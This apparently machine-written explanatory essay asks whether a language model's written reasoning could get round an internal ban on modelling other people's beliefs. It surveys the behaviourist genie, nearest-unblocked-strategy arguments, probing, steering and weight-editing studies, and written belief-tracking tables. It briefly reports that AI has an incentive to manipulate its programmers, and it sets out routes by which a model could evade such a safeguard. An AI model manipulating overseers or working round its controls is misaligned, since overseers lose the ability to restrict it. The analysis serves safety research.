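# Written reasoning about other minds as a way around internal bans on modelling them

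## What is a ban on modelling minds, and why might written reasoning escape it?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict behaviour. People use it whenever they explain something or keep a secret, and large language models, the systems behind current chatbots and AI agents, have learned a working version of it from human text. Some writers on AI safety think certain powerful systems would be safer with little or no theory of mind. In a language model, engineers could try to remove or reduce it by finding and suppressing the patterns inside the network that represent other people's beliefs.

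Such a model could still reason in writing. Most current models work through a problem in text before they answer, and many can also run programs or query other models. A model whose network no longer held a usable record of what someone believes might work out the belief in writing and then use that text as input. No published experiment appears to have tested this whole process. The reasons to expect it come from older arguments about restricted agents and from how language models compute.

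### The behaviourist genie

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea of a ban on modelling minds in *Behaviorist genie*, a page he wrote for the website Arbital. A behaviourist genie is an AI "averted from modeling minds in more detail than some whitelisted class of models", where "whitelisted" means explicitly permitted. The word "genie" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* explains that it means an AI that carries out people's orders, each of limited scope, whereas a "sovereign" would pursue long-term goals on its own. "Behaviourist" alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided talk of people's inner mental lives. The genie may still use crude models of people, and it can understand material things well enough to invent nanotechnology.

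Yudkowsky hoped that this restriction would reduce four dangers together. The most familiar is that an AI might deceive or manipulate its programmers. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that an AI has an incentive to do this by default, because influencing its programmers or users helps it reach any goal that depends on them at some step. Even an AI that faithfully follows instructions would forecast more success if its users gave it easier ones. Skilled manipulation requires predicting how a particular person will respond to a particular message, which the genie would do poorly.

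Another danger is what Bostrom calls "mindcrime". An AI under pressure to predict people accurately might build models of them so detailed that the models are themselves conscious. Arbital's *Mindcrime* points out that this could happen without an exact copy of anyone, and that an AI weighing many possibilities about each person could run far more such models than there are human beings. According to Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an AI that thought hard about alien civilisations might also end up simulating a hostile mind, which could then gain power over it, for instance by blackmail. One commenter there called this worry "really unconcerning", and it is the most speculative of the four. The remaining danger is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs better versions of itself. Because an AI is also a mind, a limit on modelling minds would hinder this somewhat.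 Yudkowsky did not think the restriction would be enough by itself, and the researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on Arbital, doubted that anyone would accept such a loss of usefulness.

Yudkowsky sketches two ways to build a behaviourist genie. In the first, the AI may modify itself, and internal machinery detects when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about minds and routes it to a set of approved mind-models. This requires reliably detecting every attempt to model a human, including when the AI models something that humans have partly affected. In the second, the AI runs on known algorithms and does not improve itself, and its builders have given it little skill at modelling people. Suppressing belief representations in a language model relies on detection, like the first design, and applies to a system with a known algorithm, like the second, although much of what the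 system has learned remains obscure.

For the known-algorithm design, Yudkowsky describes the remaining job as keeping the AI from "spilling over and creating other human models somewhere else" through self-modification or building subordinate agents. He also wanted a whitelist that the AI never evades "even emergently", meaning even when nothing in the system is aiming at evasion. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* compares this to how people, unable to rewire their brains to do arithmetic better, made calculators out of objects in the world around them. An AI with a large gap between how it thinks and how it would prefer to think might do something similar, and some cases could go unnoticed even under constant supervision.

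Yudkowsky was writing before language models reasoned at length in text, and he had other kinds of machine in mind, but his argument extends easily to language models. A model's written notes are outside its network much as a calculator is outside the brain, and so is a program the model writes or a second model it questions. If a belief that the network is banned from representing appears in any of these, a model of a human exists outside the network.

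### Noor and the oat milk

Psychologists have a standard test for theory of mind, the false-belief task, in which test-takers predict what a person will think or do when that person holds a belief the test-takers know is wrong. In the classic version, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Test-takers then say where Sally will look for the toy when she comes back. Anyone who answers "in the box" has reported where the toy is without considering that Sally doesn't know it was moved.

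Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, had a language model fill in a story template to produce many new tests of this kind. In one story, a customer asks for a cappuccino with oat milk, and Noor, the barista, fills a pitcher with it. While she is busy with another task, a coworker who did not hear the request swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she does not.

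If Noor sees the swap, her belief matches the facts, and a reader who ignores her and keeps track of only the milk will get the answer right. If she doesn't see it, the pitcher holds almond milk, but she believes it holds oat milk and will presumably make the drink. Gandhi and colleagues counted a success on the unseen swap only when the model also passed the version in which Noor sees it, because otherwise a model could pass without tracking the swap.

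Some questions about Noor require more inference than others. Inferring what she believes from what she saw takes one step. Predicting what she will do takes another, because her action depends on both her belief and what she wants. Working backwards from her action to her belief is harder still, since the reader must also guess what she saw. Human participants scored only 82% on such backward questions when the character's belief was true and 72% when it was false.

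Mind-modelling is any computation, inside a model or in text, that works out what another agent believes, wants or intends. It isn't limited to stories about people. Arbital gives the example of reading the directions on a toaster oven, where the reader tries to work out what the writer meant.

### From text to activations and back again

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through the network's layers, often dozens of them. At each layer, the network recombines the numbers and adds information from earlier tokens, so the list for "pitcher" can reflect which pitcher it is and what has happened to it. These intermediate numbers are called activations. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software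 picks one.

The software appends that token to the text and runs the procedure again. Activations at earlier positions stay available to later ones, but only the chosen token passes from the top of the network back to the bottom. A single pass is limited to a fixed number of layers, but a model that writes two hundred tokens before answering gets two hundred further passes, each of which can start from conclusions that earlier passes put into words.

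A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought or a scratchpad, is the text a model writes for itself before it answers. For Noor's story, the model might write that a coworker made the swap, then that Noor was busy and did not see it, then that she still thinks the milk is oat milk. When the model writes its answer, that last sentence is part of its input, just as if the story had included it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites work by Scott Emmons and colleagues in which the trace became a necessary part of the computation once tasks were difficult enough, and adds that changes in training or architecture could end this.

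Gandhi and colleagues' results hint, by analogy only, that a belief stated in the text can help a model predict what someone will do. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to predict what characters in Noor's position would do after an unseen change, and it was right 81% of the time. When they told it to reason in writing first, the figure rose to 88%, and when the story itself stated what the character had originally believed, it rose to 92%. Nobody had suppressed anything inside GPT-4, so these figures cannot show that text makes up for a missing representation. Gandhi and colleagues also cautioned that, once a model had seen one worked example of the reasoning, copying its pattern was enough to solve most items. That is a flaw in a test of understanding, and it is also a problem for a ban on mind-modelling, because a fixed written routine may give the right answer about Noor with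 little theory of mind behind it.

An internal ban is a measure that removes or penalises belief representations in a model's activations or in its weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer computes. Such a ban is feasible only because researchers can find these representations. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) fed stories like Noor's to a small model and used a simple classifier on its activations to tell whether a statement about the milk was true from her point of view. An external ban forbids mind-modelling in reasoning traces, tool calls, stored notes and messages to other models.

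An internal ban doesn't by itself restrict what the model writes, but it might still interfere with the writing. The network has to compute something to produce the sentence about Noor's belief, and something more to use that sentence afterwards, so a thorough ban could block the belief either when the model writes the sentence or when it reads it back. How often that would happen depends on exactly what the ban removes.

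### The nearest unblocked strategy

A model under an internal ban could simply get worse at questions about people. Yudkowsky's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, on Arbital, gives a general reason to expect a workaround instead. If designers add a penalty to exclude the option an agent ranks best, the next-best option may well be a very similar one that the penalty doesn't cover.

He gives the example of an AI with the goal of making people happy. It starts by telling jokes and helping with the rubbish. As it grows more capable, it settles on giving people heroin, so the programmers attach a penalty to any event in which the AI administers heroin. It switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalise all forcible drugging by the AI, and it plans an external system to drug people instead, then considers paying humans to do it. In symbols,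 the programmers dislike the optimum $X_i$ of the current utility function $U_i$, so they add a penalty term $P_i$ to obtain $U_{i+1}$. This seems to work until the AI's range of options widens. Then $U_{i+1}$ has a new optimum $X_{i+1}$, which differs from $X_i$ by roughly the minimum needed to avoid $P_i$.

If the goal is to predict what Noor will do instead of to produce happiness, and the banned method is representing Noor's belief in the activations instead of giving heroin, then the reasoning trace is an obvious neighbour. In the later steps, the external system resembles a tool call, and the hired humans resemble other models that the first model can consult.

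Yudkowsky's argument applies only under three conditions. First, the agent must choose actions for their consequences, or use some other search that would favour a similar option for the same reason that it favoured the blocked one. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring options, unlike noughts and crosses, where a person can check every square. Third, the designers must lack an exact specification of what they do want.

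Language models plausibly meet these conditions during reinforcement learning, a common form of training that rewards a model for good results and is a search. If developers impose an internal ban but keep rewarding correct predictions about people, training will strengthen whatever text tends to come before a correct prediction. Text that spells out what Noor saw is a good candidate. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to evade the ban. Developers also couldn't list every way of putting a belief into words, and the toaster directions suggest how hard it would be to say where mind-modelling begins.

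The argument depends on the model still having an incentive to model minds after the ban. If training stops when the ban is introduced, nothing pushes the model towards a substitute, and it has only the habits it already had. Those habits may be enough, since current models routinely learn to reason in text, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. If the model's tasks never depend on what anyone thinks, a belief about Noor earns no reward, whether it is held internally or written down. Christiano, commenting on Arbital, thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise one thing while ruling out some bad solutions with an improvised penalty, because such a design "looks totally doomed". An internal ban on a model that still earns reward for predicting people comes uncomfortably close to that design.

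An AI can be pushed towards a substitute for a banned model even if its goals don't concern people. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) considers an AI that does not model some part of reality, or models it only crudely, such as the behaviourist genie. He asks how one would make an AI that predicts everything else in the world superbly but neither knows nor wants to know what is in your basement. He suspected that many simple attempts would yield an AI that builds something which is not technically a model of the basement but plays the same role, because the contents of the basement are connected to so much outside it. *JFK was not assassinated prior probability zero events*, a blog post, makes a related point about an agent that gives zero probability to President Kennedy's assassination. The agent behaves very oddly at first, and would send the guards home if it were in charge of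 security in Dallas. But an agent with an impossible belief may turn out not to differ much from one without it.

Noor's belief is like that basement because it affects what she pours, what she tells the customer and how she takes a complaint. A model that predicts all of those well has something that functions as the belief, whether or not a classifier on its activations detects it. A plain written record of who saw what would be enough. Yudkowsky did allow that an incomplete exclusion might be good enough in practice. The ban is meant to prevent particular harms, and a genie with some remaining ability to predict baristas might still predict people too poorly to manipulate its programmers.

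His advice on the general problem was to have an AI choose from a set of approved strategies instead of from all strategies except a list of bad ones. The behaviourist genie fits that advice by definition. An internal ban that detects and suppresses belief representations does the opposite, because whatever the detector misses remains available. A whitelist may also fail. Arbital raises the possibility of an approved model of gravity that secretly encodes a human being. A trace allowed to discuss only milk and pitchers could encode Noor's belief in a similar way.

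## How do models represent other people's beliefs, and what would an internal ban remove?

Before engineers can suppress a model's representation of another person's belief, they have to find it. Researchers have looked for these representations by training classifiers to read beliefs from a model's activations, and by altering the activations to see whether the model's answers change. Engineers need both kinds of evidence, because deleting a pattern that a classifier can read achieves little if the model never uses it.

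### Reading a belief from the activations

The usual tool for reading a belief representation is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. Given a list of activations $x$, the probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list $w$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that some statement is true. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit labelled examples, penalizing confident mistakes most heavily, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The weights also define a direction, and the estimate rises the further the activation vector lies along it.

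Much of the later work builds on a study by Zhu and colleagues, who used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, and BigToM, the collection of stories by Gandhi and colleagues that includes Noor's. They paired each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They then labelled whether the statement was true from the point of view of the character, such as Noor, and whether it was true for a reader who knows everything in the story.

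They then trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Probes on many heads predicted the all-knowing reader's label accurately. Most did no better than guessing on Noor's label, but probes on a small group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Some individual heads let a probe distinguish all four combinations of the two labels, so each of these heads carried information about both points of view.

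Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) warn in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that a sufficiently powerful probe may succeed by learning the task itself instead of decoding the model's solution, and that a model may not use the information a probe finds.

### Pushing the belief up

Zhu and colleagues tested for use by steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations or removing one. They picked the heads with the best probe scores and changed each head's output $a$ to

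$$a' = a + \alpha s\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the chosen direction, $s$ is how widely activations normally vary along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The most effective direction was the one that marked a statement as true for the character and false for the all-knowing reader.

Steering Mistral along this direction raised its accuracy on questions about what a character believes from 33% to 66% in false-belief stories. Its accuracy in true-belief stories fell from 95% to 85%, partly because it more often failed to give a usable answer. The share of stories in which it got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%. Steering along a random direction made almost no difference. The original 33% was worse than guessing between the two options because the model usually answered with what was really in the pitcher.

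Steering worked less well on the second model Zhu and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-7B. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but its true-belief accuracy fell from 73% to 63%, and the share of stories in which it got both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%. Steering seems mainly to have replaced one kind of error with another. In Mistral, applying the direction taken from questions about beliefs to questions about actions raised false-belief accuracy from 30% to 40%. This transfer is better evidence that the direction has something to do with beliefs.

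An internal ban would have to weaken or remove the model's representation of a character's belief, but the main comparison has no condition that pushes the activations away from that belief. Even if strengthening a representation works, removing it may have little effect, since the model may have another way to reach the same answer.

Steering can also have wide side effects. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) steered a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, using the difference between its activations on correct and incorrect answers about beliefs. Accuracy on 1,000 false-belief stories rose from 32.5% to 46.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Across probes for 45 kinds of mental activity, readings for perceiving emotion rose while those for questioning fell. They concluded that emotional processing underlies the improvement, but the results show only that these readings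 changed when the answers did. Because every test story involved a false belief, a general push away from answers that match reality would also have raised the score.

### How a model looks up a belief

None of this explains how a model works out a belief. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

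They call the mechanism they found a lookback, and it works rather like a cloakroom ticket. The network makes two copies of a reference. One stays beside a piece of information in the story, like the half of the ticket pinned to a coat, and the other moves to where the network may need that information. When the two copies match, attention retrieves the information beside the first. For Carla and the cup, the steps are as follows.

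1. The network gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, a mark for whether it came first or second of its kind. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink.
2. It copies the IDs for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", which now carries a record of who put it where. In this model, that record is present in layers 33 to 38.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the network copies their IDs to the last token of the prompt. Attention matches them with the record at "coffee" and fetches the ID "second drink", though not yet the word itself. Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.
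4. The last token holds "second drink" from about layer 34 to layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56 the network matches this ID to the drink and fetches the word "coffee", in what they call the answer lookback.

The best evidence for these steps comes from an experiment by Prakash and colleagues. They took a second story with the characters and containers in reverse order and with new drinks, to which the correct answer was "tea". They then copied the activations at its last token into the model's run on the original story. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is correct for neither story. This is the expected answer if the copied activations represented "first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story. When they copied activations from after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because by then the activations represented the word itself.

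The model uses another lookback to track what characters can see. If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob, the model attaches a visibility ID to that sentence. At later tokens, it looks back to this ID, retrieves information about Bob, and uses it to update what Carla knows. Prakash and colleagues suspect that this information is Bob's ordering ID, but they couldn't tell from stories with only two characters. They found evidence for the same general mechanism in two other models and in BigToM stories.

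So the model can wait until a question requires it to work out that Carla thinks it's coffee, using records of who did what and who could see it. It doesn't need to store her belief as it reads. Those records are useful for following almost any story, so they would be hard to ban without also making the model worse at understanding stories in general.

### Where belief separates from reality

A later experiment found a narrower target for a ban. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short texts in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. They found that a "value slot", a few directions in the activations, holds a colour, while a separate "router" at the end of the question determines whether the model answers with the colour Anna believes or the true one.

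The model uses the slot for questions about reality as well as belief. Steele and colleagues found that the directions controlling answers about Anna's belief controlled answers about the real cup almost as well. Deleting the slot would therefore also damage the model's ability to answer questions about plain facts. Belief and reality do have separate routers. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router cut correct answers about beliefs from 95.6% to zero, and the model tended to give the true colour instead. Removing a random set of directions of the same size had almost no effect.

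This experiment comes the closest of these to a working internal ban, and it complicates the case for an escape through writing. Anna's belief was in the text in plain words, yet the model could no longer report it. A ban on the router might therefore also stop a model from using a belief it had written in its own reasoning trace. But the models had to complete a sentence with a single colour without first reasoning in writing, and Steele and colleagues didn't ask them to predict anyone's actions. A reasoning model might avoid the need for the belief router by rephrasing the question, for instance by asking which colour Anna last saw.

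They also compared beliefs that a text asserts with beliefs that a model must derive from what someone saw. Changing which event the character saw flipped the derived belief in about 99% of cases, whereas adding a sentence about visibility left an asserted belief unchanged in at least 95%. The model stored both kinds of belief in largely the same slot. A ban that only stopped the model from deriving beliefs from what someone saw could therefore leave it able to use a belief that someone, or the model itself, had written down.

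Relying on a probe might lead engineers to target the wrong part of a model. In one model, a probe at the colour word could tell with perfect accuracy whether the word described Anna's belief or reality. But the model selects between the two later, in the router, rather than in the slot at that position.

### How stable are these representations?

A ban built on one set of stories has to keep working on others. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) probed models of different sizes and found that belief representations improve with size and with fine-tuning (training after the initial training), but that even changes that kept a prompt's meaning could impair them. Van Duijn and colleagues summarise the results as showing that representations of the all-knowing reader's view are fairly stable, while those of other people's beliefs are sensitive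 to wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports a similar weakness in probes for whether a statement is true, which do worse as inputs become less familiar.

If the direction for Noor's belief shifts when someone rewords the prompt, a ban that removes the old direction will miss the new one. More encouragingly, Steele and colleagues found that a router trained on sentences with "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", though they tested this in only one model.

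The location of the representations varies too. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) probed models that take video as well as text, using simple animated scenes in which closed doors block a character's view. They could read the character's belief accurately from many attention heads, from the middle layers to the last, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found only a small group of such heads in Mistral. Li and colleagues attribute the wide spread to the simplicity of the scenes. Whatever the reason, engineers would probably have to find the heads to target again for each model and each kind of input.

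There is still little evidence that models use these representations. Van Duijn and colleagues rate it as sparse for models answering questions and list none for agents during an interaction, where a ban would matter most.

### A model's own beliefs

Researchers also use the word "belief" for what a model itself treats as true, which a ban on mind-modelling should leave intact. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) examines, for example, whether changing one such belief correctly changes others that follow from it. In Noor's story, the model's own belief is that the pitcher contains almond milk.

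In the mathematics of prediction, a "belief state" is a probability distribution over the hidden conditions that might be producing what an observer sees. After each new observation $o$, the observer updates the distribution $b$ by the rule

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto P(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s)\, b_t(s).$$

The sum gives the probability of each condition $s'$, based on how conditions tend to change. The first factor gives more weight to conditions that would make the new observation likely. A weather forecaster who is 70% sure that a storm is coming has a belief state without modelling anyone's mind. Removing belief states in general would remove the ability to predict under uncertainty.

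The two meanings overlap when the hidden condition is what someone believes. Much of the text a language model processes was written by people, whose beliefs affected what they wrote. A good belief state for predicting Noor's next line of dialogue would include a probability that she thinks the milk is oat milk. Engineers therefore can't exempt every belief state from the ban, because some contain the representations of other people's beliefs that they want to remove.

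### Subtracting a direction

The most direct form of internal ban changes the activations while the model runs. If $v$ is a direction of length one that represents someone's belief, engineers can replace each activation vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

The product $v \cdot h$ measures how far the activations extend along the belief direction, and the formula removes that amount. Steele and colleagues did this with several directions at once when they removed the router. A cruder version subtracts a fixed amount, $h' = h - \alpha v$. This shifts the activations for "Noor thinks it's oat milk" and "Noor thinks it's almond milk" by the same distance, so later layers can still use the difference between them. Fixed shifts can still change behaviour, and researchers have used them to counter a model's awareness of being tested.

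Even after the exact subtraction, the story still contains the sentence stating that Noor did not see the swap, and the model can still report it. If the belief is also present along another direction, or if a later layer works it out again from the records of who saw what, the subtraction doesn't remove it. The model also keeps its general ability to draw conclusions, including from a rule such as "someone who misses a change expects things to be as they were".

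### Penalising the probe's success

Engineers could instead train the model not to form the representation. One simple way is to add a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$L(\phi) = L_{\text{task}}(\phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\hat{y}_\phi - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the model's weights, $L_{\text{task}}$ measures its errors on ordinary tasks, and $\hat{y}_\phi$ is the probe's estimate that a statement is true from the character's point of view. The penalty is zero when the probe is reduced to guessing at random, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to task errors. The belief experiments described here all studied models that had already been trained, so we can only infer how training with this penalty would affect belief representations.

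If training penalizes what a probe detects, the model's representation of someone's belief will likely move to a part of the activations the probe doesn't read. Suppose the probe reads only the first of two numbers in the activations. Training can drive that number to zero, which removes the penalty, while the second number comes to encode the same belief. Engineers could keep retraining the probe to find the representation again, which would make it harder to hide in the places they check.

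A deeper limitation of linear probes is that they can miss a belief even when they can read the facts that determine it. In Noor's story, her belief depends on which milk is in the pitcher now and whether she saw the swap. If she saw it, she believes the pitcher holds the milk that is really there, and if she didn't, she believes it holds the other milk. Computer scientists call this relation "exclusive or", and no weighted sum of the two facts can express it. A model could store both facts separately, in a form that any linear probe could read, while a linear probe for Noor's belief found nothing. The model would avoid the penalty but could still work out the belief by combining the facts in a later layer that nobody was probing, or in writing.

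### Editing the weights

The remaining form of ban changes the finished model's weights. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, estimated how much a small change to each weight would affect a model's performance on theory-of-mind questions. They marked the most sensitive weights with a mask $m$, a list of ones and zeros. Because some of those weights also matter for language in general, they made a second mask $m'$ for the weights most important to ordinary text and left those out. The edit then amounts to

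$$m'' = m \odot (1 - m'), \qquad W' = (1 - m'') \odot W + m''\mu,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices and $\mu$ is the average of the weights in it that the mask leaves alone. The masks covered at most about five weights in every 100,000.

These tiny edits greatly reduced some models' scores. Llama-3-8B's average on eight kinds of theory-of-mind question fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 66.9% to 43.4%. These figures make the method look somewhat more effective than it is, because Wu and colleagues reported the mask size that lowered each model's theory-of-mind scores the most. Even with the mask size chosen this way, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions kept almost the same average, and its accuracy on one false-belief test rose from 18.5% to 54.5%. Jamba, a model with a different design, improved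 slightly.

The edit also damaged abilities other than reasoning about false beliefs. In stories about a mislabelled container, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on questions about characters who had been informed of the truth fell from 94.5% to 81.5%. Most of the edited models did worse on a broad test of general knowledge, and many had trouble repeating a passage word for word. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way these models keep track of each token's position. Their edit seems to have weakened theory of mind, along with other abilities, by making the models worse at keeping their place in a text.

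After an edit of this kind, the model's input still includes the story's statements about who saw what. The edit also doesn't target any particular encoding of a belief. But its side effects could make a written workaround harder. A model that has trouble copying a passage accurately may also have trouble using its own notes about Noor, though it would have the same trouble with notes about anything else.

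## How could written text do the work of a suppressed belief representation?

An internal ban doesn't remove the story from the prompt, so a model could write down the events in order and use a simple rule to work out what Noor believes. This works only if the model can still write the steps and use them afterwards.

### Noor's belief as a table

The model can begin by listing every event that affects the pitcher, what the pitcher held afterwards, and whether Noor saw it happen.

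| Event | Pitcher then holds | Did Noor see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noor fills the pitcher | oat milk | yes |
| A coworker swaps the milk | almond milk | no |

The model finds what Noor believes by crossing out the rows she didn't see and reading the last one left, which gives oat milk. It finds what is actually in the pitcher by reading the last row of the full table, which gives almond milk. If Noor does see the swap, the model crosses out no rows and both answers are almond milk. The rule therefore gives the correct answers in both versions of the story, as Gandhi and colleagues required.

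In symbols, let $c_i$ be what the pitcher holds after event $i$, and let $s_i$ be 1 if Noor saw that event and 0 if she didn't. After $n$ events,

$$\text{contents} = c_n, \qquad \text{Noor's belief} = c_k, \quad k = \max\{i : s_i = 1\}.$$

The two can differ only if something happened after the last event she saw.

Predicting what Noor will do takes one more comparison, between what she last saw in the pitcher and the customer's order, which was oat milk. If they match, she pours, and if they don't, she starts again with a fresh pitcher. After an unseen swap they match, so she pours the almond milk. The rule depends on Noor wanting to get the order right, which isn't stated in the text.

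A model can write the result as a belief, such as "Noor thinks the pitcher holds oat milk", or as a record of what Noor saw, such as "last contents Noor saw: oat milk". The second version has no mental verb and could appear in a stockroom log. Both count as mind-modelling, but they may place different demands on the network that reads them.

Most of the difficulty is in filling in the table's last column. In the story, Noor was busy with another task, and the model has to infer from this that she missed the swap. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the mistakes in models' reasoning traces, and one recurring type is getting this column wrong. In the paper's example, a model concludes that Owen believes an object is in its latest location, although he had left the room before anyone moved it there.

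The table can also be missing a row. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote a story in which Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. While he is out, Lin moves it to a suitcase. Anthropic's model Claude listed these events, noted that the last thing Adu knew was that the flower was on the chest, and answered that he would look there. But the flower is in plain view on top of the suitcase, so Adu would see it as soon as he came back, and the table needed a row for that moment. None of the models tested got this right. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people notice the missing step by picturing the scene.

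### Leaving out what Noor missed

Another method, perspective-taking, needs no table. De Haan and colleagues describe it as a prompting strategy and credit it to Alex Wilf and colleagues. The model first cuts the story down to what the character knows, then answers from the shorter version. In Noor's version, a customer asks for oat milk and Noor fills the pitcher with it. This version leaves out the swap, so "What is in the pitcher?" and "What does Noor think is in the pitcher?" have the same answer.

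Shortening the story could matter a great deal under an internal ban. In the experiment by Steele and colleagues, a model that had lost its router for beliefs tended to answer with the facts instead. In the shortened story the facts match Noor's beliefs, so the surviving router for facts should be enough to answer correctly. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the same network would still have to shorten the story, which means working out what Noor missed.

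Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write a long trace before answering, sometimes take this step without being told to. In one of de Haan and colleagues' stories, Ama saves a lunch seat for Abi, who has gone home sick. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude listed the events in order, noted that Ama had been in a rehearsal all morning, and concluded that she didn't know Abi was ill.

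### Working back from an action

The table can be used to infer what someone believes from what they saw, but it is less useful when the only clue is what they did. Suppose a reader knows that Noor emptied the pitcher and reached for the oat milk, but not whether she saw the swap. The reader would guess that she had noticed it.

In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) developed thought-tracing, a written method for such cases that follows one character through a story.

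1. The model goes through the text sentence by sentence, marks the character's actions, and writes down what the character perceived at each point.
2. It writes four guesses about what the character is thinking, each with equal weight.
3. At each new event, it updates every guess in words.
4. When the character acts, the model rates how likely that action would be if each guess were true, choosing from six options that run from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". These ratings become the new weights.
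5. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, the method draws a new set in proportion to the weights, which tends to discard the unlikely ones. If the guesses have become too similar, the model rewords them.
6. The model writes a weighted summary of the guesses and inserts it into the story at that point.

The weight on guess $h^{(i)}$ after action $a$ is

$$w^{(i)} = \frac{p(a \mid h^{(i)})}{\sum_j p(a \mid h^{(j)})}.$$

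If there are only two guesses about what Noor believes, the model might put the chance that she empties the pitcher at 90% if she thinks it holds almond milk and 10% if she thinks it holds oat milk. The guesses would then get weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The beliefs remain written as sentences throughout, while ordinary code runs the loop and does the arithmetic, so the method is partway towards a program that tracks beliefs outside the model.

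Kim and colleagues tested it on 600 questions from ParaphrasedToMi, a set of reworded stories in the style of Sally and Anne. The results below are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length by default.

| GPT-4o | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| Reasoning step by step | 76.0% | 58.0% | 67.0% |
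| With thought-tracing | 84.5% | 67.5% | 76.0% |

Writing out its reasoning roughly doubled GPT-4o's score on false-belief questions. This is about as close as ordinary benchmarks come to showing a model that uses beliefs poorly internally but does better when it reasons in writing. But GPT-4o's network was intact, and its lower scores on true-belief questions suggest that writing made it more likely to assume that a character had missed something.

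Kim and colleagues report that thought-tracing improved every model on every benchmark, but their figures include an exception. On questions about a person searching a house for an object, Llama 3.3 70B scored 47% alone and 44% with thought-tracing. Its score rose to 58% only when it also reasoned step by step.

### The same network has to read the notes

The model's reasoning trace goes back through the same network as the story, so a ban active at every token affects the trace too. If the ban subtracts the direction that represents Noor's belief, it does so both at the swap in the story and at the word "thinks" in the trace. The sentence "Noor thinks it's oat milk" would still be in the trace, but later layers might be unable to use it, as happened with Anna's belief in the router experiment.

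Written reasoning could still work if the ban blocks only some uses of the concept of belief. For example, the ban might only stop the model from working out what someone believes from what they saw. The model could then list the events in writing, cross out the rows for events the person didn't see, and use the result like any other stated belief.

The route could also work if the text turns the question about belief into a lookup. "What does Noor think is in the pitcher?" becomes "What is in the last row that Noor saw?" That substitution takes some grasp of the word "think", but a fixed rule would be enough, and a user could supply it in the prompt. The network then only has to fetch a word from a list.

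Both escapes fail if the ban damages something the notes depend on. The table below gives the likely effect of disabling different parts of a model. These are inferences from the experiments on belief representations, because none of those experiments let the model reason in writing after the change.

| What the ban disables | "Noor thinks it holds oat milk" | "Last contents Noor saw: oat milk" |
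|---|---|---|
| Deriving a belief from what someone saw | Usable, if the model gets there by crossing out rows | Usable |
| Choosing the believed answer over the true one | Probably unusable | Probably usable |
| Tracking who can see what | Model can't work out what to write | Same, unless the story states who saw each event |
| The storage that beliefs and facts share | Unusable | Unusable |
| Keeping track of positions in a text | Unreliable | Unreliable |

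The plain wording does better than the mental wording only in the row for the belief router, the most precise target researchers have found so far. Bans further down the table block the written route more thoroughly and also do more harm to ordinary reading.

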